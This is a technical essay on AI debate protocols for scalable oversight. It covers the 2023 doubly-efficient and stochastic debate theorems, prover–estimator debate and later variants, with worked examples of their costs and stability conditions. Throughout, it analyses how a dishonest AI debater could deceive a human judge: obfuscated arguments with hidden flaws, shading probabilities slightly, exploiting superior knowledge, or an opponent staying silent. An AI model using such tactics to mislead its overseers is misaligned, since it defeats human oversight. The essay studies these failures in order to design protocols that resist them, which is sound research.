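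Unlimited computing power does not help Alice because the transcript she needs does not exist. Each entry follows from the earlier ones or from a fixed human answer, so a program has only one transcript without a wrong entry. Of the 32 ways to fill in the five entries above, 31 contain a mistake, and the correct one ends in "no". A liar therefore has zero chance of going undetected here. In sum-check, a lying prover can go undetected through a lucky random draw, but this protocol has no random draws.

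The judge must also check that the transcript ends with the answer Alice claims. The printed protocol omits this check. Without it, Alice could claim yes, write a correct transcript that ends in no, and leave Bob with no mistake to name. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a later version in which Bob may also object to the final output. The paper describes this version for circuits, whose wiring determines which entries the judge reads, so Bob cannot mislead the judge about them. For a circuit with 2^20 gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the number of the gate Bob names, one for the value Alice gave it, and two for the values of its inputs. This is close to the minimum, because the judge must read at least log n bits to settle a debate about a function that depends on all n bits of its input.

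In the 2023 version, the honest debaters again need O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(l log T). The judge's time no longer depends on the memory, and it grows only logarithmically with the length of the computation. If a human question is built from 1,000 earlier entries in a transcript of 2^20, the judge needs 1,000 addresses of 20 bits each. For a transcript of 2^40 entries, about a trillion, each address would be 40 bits.

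Brown-Cohen and colleagues class this protocol as debate with cross-examination, but it needs little of what the 2020 version used. That version used copies of a debater to answer questions about a record too long for anyone to write down. Here the record has only T entries, so Alice can write it herself before Bob says anything, which prevents her from adapting it to his objection. The protocol keeps only one feature of cross-examination, which is that the judge may pick out a few entries and ignore the rest.

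Suppose the program requires a judgment on whether each pair of clauses in a 1,000-clause contract is contradictory. There are 499,500 pairs, so a lawyer spending a minute on each would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. In the debate, a lawyer judges only one pair, but Alice and Bob each have to predict the answers for all of them.

### When Alice proposes the solution

Clients usually want someone to write a contract, and not merely to check one. In a third protocol, Alice first submits a witness, here a draft contract with a justification for each part. The two debaters then hold the transcript debate about the program that checks this witness. This covers every problem in NP, even when the check consults the oracle, and the costs are those of the transcript protocol. (The theorem as printed leaves out the logarithm in the debaters' time, but its proof does not remove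 it.)

Bob has the easier task. To win, he only has to run the checking program on the contract Alice submitted and point to the place where it fails. He doesn't have to show that no good contract exists, which might be impossible in any reasonable time.

The definition understates Alice's computation because it assumes she already has the witness and doesn't count the time it takes to find one. This is harmless when the model is good at finding solutions, as one would hope of a model trained to draft contracts. It matters a great deal for a claim such as "RSA-2048 has a factor below X". If the claim is true, the factor is a witness that anyone can check with one division, but an honest Alice who can't find it has nothing to submit and loses. A verdict against her therefore means only that she has not produced a valid solution, though one may exist.

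### What self-play rewards

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to train the debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself. For each question, they define a game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her claim and Bob's is the probability that the judge rejects it, so the payoffs add up to 1. If the answer is yes, completeness gives Alice a strategy that earns at least c against every opponent, and if it is no, soundness gives Bob one that earns at least 1 − s. Both c and 1 − s are above 1/2, so the side with the true answer can always earn more than its opponent, even when its own time is limited and its opponent's is not. In the protocols above, it earns 1 and its opponent earns 0.

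A model in training can only learn strategies that it can carry out. In the version published at ICML 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that when debaters have unlimited computing power, the honest one might have to search through every possible solution to win. A real model could not do that, so the reward would go to whichever side was more persuasive without the search. Limiting the honest side's time removes this gap between the game in the theorem and the game that the models actually play.

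A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue that training is much more stable when honesty is dominant than when a player's best honest strategy depends on how the other plays. When honesty is dominant, an honest debater doesn't have to adapt whenever its opponent learns a new tactic. They offer this as a general observation about training and did not test it on debates.

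The game argument shows which behavior training would reward, but not that training would produce it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on training succeeding. After training, they would remove the human judge. The two models would still debate each new question, and the user would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected. The user would therefore rely on Bob to object when Alice is wrong, though Bob would no longer be rewarded for objecting.

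Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. Equal ability is too strong a requirement for the 2023 protocols, which let the liar have far more computing power than the honest debater. But the honest debater must be able to run the whole program, including its predictions of human judgement, and for some tasks this takes rare expertise. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions Robert Moses, who gained enormous power in New York by placing a few key phrases in laws whose sponsors did not understand them. The other debater would have to know the law as well as Moses did to catch him. The protocols do need a truthful debater, because if Bob stays silent, a false transcript passes even if its mistake is easy to find.

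The predictions also have to be extremely accurate. In the contract with half a million questions, a debater that predicts 99.99 per cent of the answers correctly gets about 50 wrong. An honest Alice with this record would lose, because a dishonest Bob needs only one of her mistakes to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect prediction may be too much to assume, and leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

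### Every step in writing

These guarantees require the debaters to be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. The 2023 paper calls this a "key requirement, and limitation". Nobody will read most of the reasoning, but all of it has to exist, and its length must be polynomial in the size of the question.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes what this would mean for a model that writes software. The model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the debates of 2018, it would only have had to explain the parts that its opponent questioned. The 2025 paper, whose authors include all three from the 2023 paper, calls this "a significant sacrifice".

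The same requirement rules out obfuscated arguments, because they need claims that neither side can evaluate. Each entry in a transcript either follows a rule or predicts a human answer, and an honest Bob can work out its right value. The program divides up the question, so Alice can't choose how to do it. If she submits her own argument as a witness, the program checks each step. A person asked whether RSA-2048 has no factor below some huge number X would not accept this as evident. Alice would have to support it by trying every possible factor below X, and no computer could write out so many divisions. The honest argument, that the number is not prime because it fails a standard test, needs only a few thousand multiplications of 617-digit numbers, which a computer can easily write down.

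The 2023 protocols cover only conclusions with written proofs of polynomial length, a limit that Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020. Barnes and Christiano had suggested that a model imitating a human judge could read such proofs in full, but someone would then have to trust the imitation on every step. In the 2023 protocols, a real person decides the disputed step, and the number of human answers falls from as many as T to one. The protocols thus reduce the human oversight needed for problems that people could in principle have checked anyway.

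Li and colleagues describe these as "certain limited classes of problems". Formally, the class is broad, since it contains everything a program can decide in polynomial time with the help of human answers. It leaves out many problems in PSPACE, such as finding the winner of a long board game, unless the answer has a short justification. In practice, the more important omissions are probably tasks that AI systems do well for reasons they can't write down. A model may have learned a quick and reliable rule of thumb from its training data, and the only justification people could check might be about as long as the data.

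The authors' view of such tasks has shifted a little. In 2023 they thought that some fast computations might have no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length. The 2024 post argues that one must exist if human judgement is itself a computation and any computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. The only remaining problem would then be the transcript's length. Even that conclusion may be too optimistic. People could check every multiplication inside a neural network if it were written out, but this would show only that the network gave a certain answer, not that the answer was right.

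One remedy is to let Alice write a short transcript first and expand only the entry that Bob disputes. Suppose a model can answer each of 1,000 questions in one step, but justifying any one answer to a person takes 1,000 steps. The full transcript would have a million entries. If Alice instead writes the 1,000 answers and then the 1,000 steps supporting the one Bob disputes, the debate has 2,000 entries.

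This saving reintroduces the problem of obfuscated arguments. People can no longer answer the questions in the short transcript, and the models may not be able to answer some of them either. If a dishonest Alice answers 1,000 of these questions and gets exactly one wrong, Bob may have to expand all of them to find the error, which again takes a million steps. If the questions are as hard as factoring, he can't expand any of them.

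The 2024 post explores a way for Bob to expose such a bluff. He secretly plants an answer in a similar question and puts the question to a fresh copy of Alice. This is easy for factoring, because he can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask about the product. If the copy claims to know that some range contains no factor when he knows that it does, he has caught a lie. But for some questions nobody knows how to plant an answer. Bitcoin-style puzzles, for example, require finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a prescribed output, and the function is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output. A reader of the post also pointed out that the copy can simply reply that it doesn't know. Bob would then have to show that his question is as hard as the ones in Alice's argument, and the authors had no way to make that comparison precise.

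## Debate when human judgement varies

The transcript debate works only if every question to a person has one fixed answer, but people disagree. If 100 lawyers read the same clause, 70 might call it ambiguous and 30 might not. An entry such as "this clause is ambiguous" is then neither right nor wrong, so Bob has nothing definite to object to. The 2023 paper has a second protocol for this situation, in which the honest side still wins more often than not. This protocol appears to need only slightly more resources than the first, but the gap is larger when actual numbers are put into the formulas.

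### Judgement as a random draw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a human judgement as the opinion of a randomly chosen person. They represent this with an oracle that answers yes to each question with a fixed probability for that question, independently each time it is asked. Developers who train language models on human ratings already treat the ratings this way. The same approach covers noisy data from the outside world, such as sensor readings.

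A program that consults such an oracle also gives random results. It counts as deciding a question if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and with probability below 1/3 when the right answer is no.

Nobody knows the oracle's probabilities exactly, and small errors can add up over a long program. If each of T steps is off by about 1/T, the final result can be off by a large amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of a population's answers to a yes-or-no question, which a few wrong answers hardly change, with whether the number of yeses is odd or even, which a single wrong answer changes. It makes little sense to ask for the second statistic when the data contain any errors.

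The Lipschitz constant K measures this sensitivity. A program is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input,

|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K · (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

The table gives rough values for some simple programs and the effect of moving every probability by 0.1 percentage points in the most damaging direction.

| Program | Change in the result | K |
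|---|---|---|
| Repeats the answer of one random person | 0.1 points | 1 |
| Takes a majority vote of 1,001 people, when 70 per cent of the population would say yes | practically none | 4 |
| Takes a majority vote of 1,001 people, when opinion is almost evenly split | 2.5 points | 25 |
| Runs a chain of 1,000 near-certain judgements, each of which keeps or reverses the conclusion so far | 43 points | 1,000 |
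| Approves a contract only if 1,000 near-certain judgements all go its way | 63 points | 1,000 |

For small errors, K is at most the average number of judgements in a run that would each reverse the result if changed. In the chain, every judgement would do so. In the evenly split vote, each person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of casting a deciding vote, which gives an average of 25 deciding votes among 1,001 people. With 70 per cent in favour, almost nobody casts a deciding vote, and K is 4 only because the definition also covers errors large enough to reverse the majority. K stays below 5 however many people vote.

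The last row is a problem for the paper's main example. The transcript debate needs only one human answer to settle a dispute about a long contract, but once answers vary, a program that requires approval of every clause has the worst possible K. It will also almost never approve a good contract with 1,000 clauses if 90 per cent of people approve each clause. A better program uses the majority answer from 101 people on each clause. This takes 101,000 questions instead of 1,000, but K falls to about 4. A later post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the general point that a program has to sample enough answers to be reliable despite the noise in them.

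### One run, written together

In the new protocol, Alice claims that the program says yes with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes it. They carry out one random run of the program together, entry by entry. Let d be 150·K, rounded up to a whole number. For each entry:

1. Alice states the probability that the entry is yes, given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. The debaters draw a random number together. Each gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point.
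3. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the entry is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob either lets the run continue or objects to Alice's probability, which ends the debate.

If Bob objects, the judge asks many people that one question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is less than 1/(4d) from the probability she stated. If the step only applies a rule, the judge applies the rule and asks nobody. If Bob never objects, the last entry decides the debate.

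Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice states that a randomly chosen person would call a certain study clearly flawed with probability 3/4. The copies supply 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number gives a draw of 0.43. This is below 0.75, so Alice leaves the study out. If the draw had been 0.90, she would have had to keep it.

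Bob may dispute Alice's claim that 3/4 of people would say the study has the flaw. The judge then asks people, and Alice wins if the fraction who say so is close to 3/4. Bob's own opinion that the study is sound does not affect the result, because the claim is about how people in general would answer.

The joint draw stops Alice from stating correct probabilities and then picking whichever entry suits her. If one of the two numbers is random and the other doesn't depend on it, the fractional part of their sum is also random. Neither number depends on the other because each debater's copy answers without access to the other's number.

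### Why the honest side has the advantage

Suppose first that Alice is honest. If Bob objects, the judge will confirm her probability at least 98 per cent of the time, and Bob will lose. If he doesn't object, the run will end in yes about as often as the program itself would.

Now suppose the true answer is no and Alice lies. If one of her probabilities is off by 3/(4d) or more, an honest Bob almost certainly notices and objects, and the judge then sides with her less than 2 per cent of the time. She can still shift every probability slightly in her favour without being caught, but K limits how much this changes the result. If every probability is within 1/d of the truth, the result changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150, or two thirds of a percentage point.

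Combining these losses gives Theorem 6.2. An honest Alice wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150)·(49/50)², or about 0.63, which the theorem rounds down to a completeness of 3/5. A dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which equals the soundness of 2/5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the program, which is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, notes that the probability of success only has to exceed 1/2. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates raises it to 99 per cent.

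The theorem gives these costs:

- The judge needs O(K²) human answers and O(K² + l·log T) time.
- The honest debaters need O(K²·T·log T) time.

The program makes at most T queries to people, so the judge saves effort only if K² is well below T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this condition as K = o(√T), meaning that K grows more slowly than √T. For programs in general, K is only guaranteed to be at most about T, so the condition excludes some of them. The close vote narrowly fails it because K is about 0.8·√N with N voters, so a debate can't settle a nearly tied vote by asking only a few people. The most useful case is when K stays the same as programs get longer.

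Theorem 7.2 extends the protocol to problems where Alice must first propose a solution, with the same resource bounds and the same odds. The researcher could then simply ask whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice would supply the research plan and justify each part, and the program would check the justifications before carrying out the plan. Formally, the theorem covers MA with access to the oracle. As in the version with fixed answers, the bounds exclude the time Alice takes to think of the plan.

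### Twenty million opinions on one question

The constant factors missing from these bounds are enormous. The number of people the judge has to ask about a contested step is

r = 192·d²·ln 100.

For K = 1, the smallest value in the table, d is 150 and r, the number of people who answer the same question, is about 19.9 million. At a minute per answer, this would take more than 160 working years in total. At the same rate, a lawyer would need about four working years to judge every pair of clauses in the 1,000-clause contract once.

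The honest debaters estimate each probability by drawing 192·d²·ln(100·T) simulated answers per step. The logarithm appears because they must get all T steps right, while the judge checks only one. For K = 1 and a million steps, this is about 80 million simulated answers per step, or 80 trillion in total. If simulating an answer takes as long as a step of the program, and that program runs for one second, an honest debater needs about two and a half years to simulate the answers.

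The 2023 paper does not give these totals, but they follow from its formulas, which are the same in the first version and the version published at ICML in 2024. The proof has also been written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, with different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. The figure of 20 million applies to the protocol as printed in the paper.

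According to the accompanying notes, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof shows that the honest side wins often enough, under a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition than the paper's. It measures running time only by the number of oracle queries. It also replaces the joint draw with a coin toss, which Irving notes in the code is a fixed part of the protocol. The formal proof therefore covers the core of the argument, but not the use of copies to produce the random number.

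The printed constants were probably chosen to keep the proof simple. The factor 192 comes from a general inequality about averages of random samples. The equally standard Hoeffding inequality reduces it to 32 with no other change, and the judge then needs 3.3 million answers. The proof also sets d to 150·K to keep Alice's gain from shading below one percentage point. If d were also reduced to 20·K, the honest side would still win at least 55 per cent of the time, and the judge would need about 59,000 answers for K = 1. A more careful analysis could presumably reduce this further. But 59,000 opinions on one question is still a large opinion poll, and the number grows with the square of K.

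The judge has to do this work only when Bob objects. If both debaters play well, Bob rarely will, because Alice will state probabilities that he can't gain by challenging. But during training the debaters are still learning when an objection succeeds, and they can learn this only from objections that a judge has settled.

"Constant" in this theorem means that the number of human answers does not grow with T, but the number can still be large. With the printed constants and K = 1, settling one objection takes 20 million answers, while running a million-step program with real people takes at most a million. Debate needs fewer human answers only for programs that ask more than 20 million questions. For the improved contract program, which asks 101,000 questions and has a K of about 4, settling a single objection would take about 300 million answers. In the slides for their ICML talk, Brown-Cohen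 and colleagues promise "only O(1) queries to human judgement" for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve, and leave out K.

"Polynomial" is just as broad. An honest debater counts as efficient under the definition even if it takes 80 million times as long as the program. The definition rules out exponential searches, but a developer can't use it to judge whether a debate is practical to run. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves note that previous work had not analysed "the practical cost of human oversight".

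### Predicting people to a tenth of a point

The debaters' 80 million samples may be the easier problem to fix. The proof treats the oracle as a black box that only answers yes or no, so the debaters have to sample it repeatedly to estimate a probability. A language model already computes probabilities for its possible next words, so it could perhaps estimate in a single step what share of people would say yes. That would remove nearly all the extra work if the estimate was accurate.

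Here the theorem makes its strongest assumption, that debaters have the same access to human judgement as the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify it by pointing out that a pre-trained model already knows a great deal about what people think, and learns more during self-play. But the protocol requires that knowledge to be very precise. For K = 1, the honest debater's probabilities must be within 1/(8d) of the truth, which is 1/1,200 when d = 150, or less than a tenth of a percentage point.

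Suppose an honest Alice says that 75 per cent of people would call the caffeine study flawed, and the true figure is 76 per cent. That is an excellent prediction by ordinary standards, but the judge accepts only errors smaller than 1/600, so Alice loses if Bob objects. If her predictions are typically off by a point, Bob can object at the first judgement in every debate and usually win, whatever the true answer is and without knowing that she is wrong. An honest Bob whose own predictions are off by a point will object to correct probabilities and lose. Even drawing 80 million samples would not help, because sampling more doesn't correct errors in a model's picture of people.

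The precision required of the honest debater has little to do with how much error would change the program's result. If 70 per cent of a population is in favour, a majority vote comes out the same even when every prediction is off by ten percentage points. Yet with a K of about 4 for this vote, the honest debater must predict to within 1/4,800, because the judge tests the probability Alice stated regardless of whether the error would have changed the result.

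Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough, but their own proof partly answers this. The proof uses only the fact that honest probabilities are within 1/(8d) of the truth, whether the error comes from sampling or from a flawed understanding of people. It remains open whether a protocol can tolerate errors of several percentage points, which one would expect from a real model.

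Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what the probabilities should mean. If 75 per cent of people say that a study is flawed, people may hold settled views that differ, or most of them may not know enough to tell and be guessing. The protocol treats both cases the same way. They suggest separating disagreement from ignorance, or replacing probabilities with some form of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Mistakes that most people share are a separate problem, because asking more people only confirms them.

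## Prover–estimator debate, 2025

The 2023 protocols rule out obfuscated arguments by requiring a complete written transcript. Recursive debate can handle questions whose full justification is too long to write out, but it allows obfuscated arguments. In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate, which keeps the recursion and lets the honest side avoid losing to such an argument without having to find its flaw.

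In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each part of it is. The paper compares this to code review, where a reviewer often can't find the bug in a long piece of code but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

### The rules

The rules fix in advance how many times Alice splits a claim (d), how many subclaims each split produces (q), and a number ρ that sets the stakes.

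1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small starting reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
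4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. The claim counts as 1 if it would be true in that case and as 0 if not. If Alice called Bob's estimate too low, she earns this result minus the estimate. If she called it too high, she earns the estimate minus the result.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with the stakes multiplied by ρ.
6. At the end a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice earns or loses the gap between the verdict and Bob's estimate in the same way. A copy of Alice that has seen nothing else of the debate supplies the evidence, so she cannot tailor it.

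Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In step 4, Alice gains on average whenever Bob's earlier estimate differs from the one his new probabilities imply and she correctly names the direction of the difference.

### Ten modules and one bug

Suppose Alice claims that a program works because each of its ten modules works. One module has a bug. Alice and her opponent, Bob, have both seen the program fail, so they know the claim is false, but neither knows which module has the bug. In the older recursive debates, Bob would have to choose one module to attack, and nine times out of ten he would choose one that works.

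Here he says that the program has no chance of working, that exactly one module is faulty, and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every module a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Every combination drawn from these probabilities contains a faulty module, which agrees with his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. (This is why Bob has to give probabilities for combinations. Ten independent estimates of 90 per cent would imply a 35 per cent chance that the program works.)

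Alice now picks a module for a person to inspect. If she calls Bob's estimate of 90 per cent too low, she gains 0.1 when the module is sound and loses 0.9 when it is faulty. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she calls it too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. If she had admitted that the program was faulty, she would have earned the starting reward, which is 0.01 in a debate with one split and ρ = 10.

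This works only because Alice doesn't know where the bug is. If she did, she could pick the faulty module, say that 90 per cent is too high and gain 0.9, even though this would expose her own claim as false. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum. In response, a reader raised the case of a prover who knows more than the estimator. Irving replied that the theory needs Bob to know what Alice knows. He thinks this is achievable if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or her context, but not if Alice is a much stronger model.

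### The theorem

An honest Alice profits from a lying Bob because he cannot eliminate his error. Suppose a claim is true and Bob gives it a probability of 20 per cent, an error of 80 percentage points. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply a different figure, Alice collects the difference at once. If they imply the same 20 per cent, he must be wrong about at least one subclaim. That error can be smaller by at most a factor of ρ, so with ρ = 4 it is at least 20 points. Alice picks that subclaim, and because the stakes are now four times as high, an error of 20 points is worth as much to her as 80 points were before. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces Bob's estimates, and Alice collects whatever is left.

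The theorem covers questions for which both a yes and a no would have a proof of polynomial length that people could check. Nobody has to write the proof out. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to Alice, for example all language models of a certain size. In the corrected version of July 2026, the theorem promises the following:

- Completeness: suppose some strategy in 𝒜 answers the question and all the subclaims correctly, and the argument is ρ-stable (defined below), each with probability at least 1 − γ over the questions. Then Alice has a strategy in 𝒜 that, for at least a share 1 − 2γ of the questions, earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every Bob, whatever his computing power.
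- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's in 𝒜, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff over the questions to P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η. A circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) can carry it out, if each gate may call a function in 𝒜.

Soundness does not require stability, so Alice can't gain from a false claim even if her argument is unstable. An unstable argument may still make her lose with a true claim.

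A second theorem applies this to training. It assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds a nearly optimal reply, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. In every such equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε if solvability and stability each fail for at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With ρ = 4 and six splits, to guarantee 95 per cent correct answers, each condition can fail for only about one question in 1.6 million.

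### Cost relative to the opponent

In 2023, an honest debater counted as efficient if its running time was polynomial in the length of a transcript that people could check. The 2025 theorem instead measures Bob's efficiency by how often he has to call Alice's strategies. Each call counts as one step, however long it takes, and if Alice becomes more powerful, the theorem guarantees a more powerful Bob too. The protocol can therefore use a model's unexplained shortcuts, because Alice has to answer the subclaims correctly but need not write down how she did it. In return, Bob loses the protection he had in 2023 against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

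The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever some small test built from calls to Alice's strategies can distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average, he shifts them in the direction the test indicates. After at most about 2^q/δ² corrections, no such test has an advantage of δ or more, so Alice can't reliably tell in which direction he is wrong.

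Nobody could carry out these corrections in practice, because each one requires the true answers. The finished circuit doesn't need those answers, so the proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists but gives no feasible way to find him. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from Britain's AISI, describes the construction as an exponential-time algorithm and conjectures that the exponential time is unavoidable.

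The bound permits a very large gap between Bob's effort and Alice's, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call "comparable". For ten subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion. The bound also grows with the number of splits, d, as ρ^(2d), because η must be smaller than the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), or lying could be rewarded as much as honesty. Searching the whole argument takes about q^d steps, so by this bound the protocol saves work only if ρ² is less than q. For ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 subclaims, which makes 2^(3q) more than 10^15. These figures are upper limits, and AISI lists removing individual factors as an open problem.

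Ordinary training might not find such a Bob. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained provers and estimators from Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights on reading-comprehension questions, using stronger commercial models in place of the human judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-weight model, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability of about 50 per cent.

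Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but they don't think the result refutes the theory. The evidence for this mismatch is weak, because models that can't split a claim sensibly aren't playing the game in the theorem. The experiment also trained the estimator on the judge's answers instead of the game's payoffs, and it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

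### Stable and unstable arguments

Stability describes how much errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable at a given split if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε whenever each subclaim is assigned the wrong truth value with probability at most ε. This must hold however the errors are correlated. The Lipschitz constant K of the 2023 protocol measured a similar sensitivity, but for independent human answers.

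Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Suppose the claim is that more than half of 90 studies find the drug effective, and 60 do. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. To overturn it every time with the lowest possible error rate per study, someone can pick a random 15 of the 60 to be wrong each time. Each study is then wrong a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4. If only 46 studies supported the drug, a single error would overturn the claim, and an error rate of 1/46 per study would be enough.

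For the same reason, the ten-module argument has a ρ of 10 when all the modules are sound. The table shows how these differences add up if every claim is split six times in the same way.

| Argument | q | ρ | ρ^6 | Claims at the bottom, q^6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies support the drug | 90 | 4 | 4,096 | 530 billion |
| 46 of 90 studies support the drug | 90 | 46 | 9.5 billion | 530 billion |
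| All ten modules must be sound | 10 | 10 | 1 million | 1 million |

The researchers estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. Every argument with q subclaims is at least q-stable, because a wrong conclusion requires at least one wrong subclaim. So the designer can always admit an unstable argument by setting ρ to q, but then training needs as many debates as the full tree has claims. For example, if Alice keeps cutting a written transcript in half, both halves must be correct, so q and ρ are both 2, and a transcript of a million steps needs about a million debates.

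The definition has changed since June 2025. The first version put a limit on errors in Bob's conditional estimates, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. The corrected version uses his unconditional estimates. In the ten-module example, Bob's unconditional estimate is a 90 per cent chance that the last module is sound, but his conditional estimate is zero if the other nine are sound. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the mistake, and became co-authors of the revised paper.

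### Do true claims have stable arguments?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect small values of ρ where a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law. They consider stability a natural requirement there, since an argument that depends on the exact values of many imprecise human judgements is suspect anyway. Mathematical proofs are different because every step must be right. The researchers hope that most questions fall clearly into one of these two groups, so that a computer could check the mathematical parts and debate could handle the rest. They have not proved this, and they acknowledge that a prover may know a true answer but have only unstable arguments for it.

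Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's views on the problem much. In her view, the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She also said the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but the protocol provides no efficiency gain for them, so her objection still applies to efficiency.

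Barnes also saw some hope, because the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. The first version of the prover–estimator paper included a theorem that if people can check enough independent evidence for each basic claim, majority votes over that evidence produce a stable argument. The main text of the revision omits this theorem. Under the corrected definition, extra evidence helps less, because Bob can make his errors coincide. If each of ten necessary conclusions rests on a majority of eleven unanimous sources, ρ is about 18, compared with 10 when each conclusion is a single subclaim.

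Independence is hard to establish. AISI warns that an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. It also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may first have to spell out what a vague question means, and if it gets this wrong, no later evidence will help. The theorems assume such steps are known to everyone, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

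Irving pointed out in the same discussion that stability would be easy if Alice did not have to know the answers. The low-degree polynomials used in the single-prover protocols could turn any argument into one with plenty of evidence. But Alice would then have to do the kind of heavy computation that the early protocols required of honest provers, and the theorem's solvability condition allows this only if she can do that computation.

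### The same problems without an estimator

The soundness guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose the debaters face many numbers like RSA-2048, each paired with a range, and half of the ranges contain a factor. Bob can answer 50 per cent every time. He is off by 50 percentage points on each number, but his errors cancel out and Alice can't exploit them. An average guarantee is enough to discourage lying in training, but it doesn't ensure a correct answer to any particular question.

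In October 2026 Li and colleagues, who all also worked on the revised 2025 paper, published a protocol that removes this weakness and handles the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob works out ρ from the structure of the argument and wins immediately if it exceeds the agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities chosen so that if Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. In the example of the 60 studies, he picks one that Alice says supports the drug. If her conclusion is false, at least 15 of the studies she says support the drug don't, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those.

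Bob never has to judge whether a subclaim is true, so his work no longer depends on how clever Alice is. An honest Alice always wins, and Bob catches a dishonest one with probability at least 1/ρ^d on each question. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both. But with ρ = 4 and six splits, Bob's chance in a single debate may be only 1 in 4,096. Catching a lie with 99 per cent probability would then take about 19,000 debates on the same question, and each debate that reaches the bottom ends with a question to a human judge. The transcript debate of 2023 needs only one human answer, but its debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

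Li and colleagues also prove that this number of repetitions is close to the minimum. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the basic questions are all different, then Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d human judgements, real or simulated, to tell true claims from false ones reliably. This holds for any protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle. A protocol that needs fewer judgements for these arguments would have to use knowledge of how people reach them, as the protocol for IP = PSPACE uses the inner workings of a computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods could be adapted to human judgement.

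## Checking one AI without an opponent, 2025–2026

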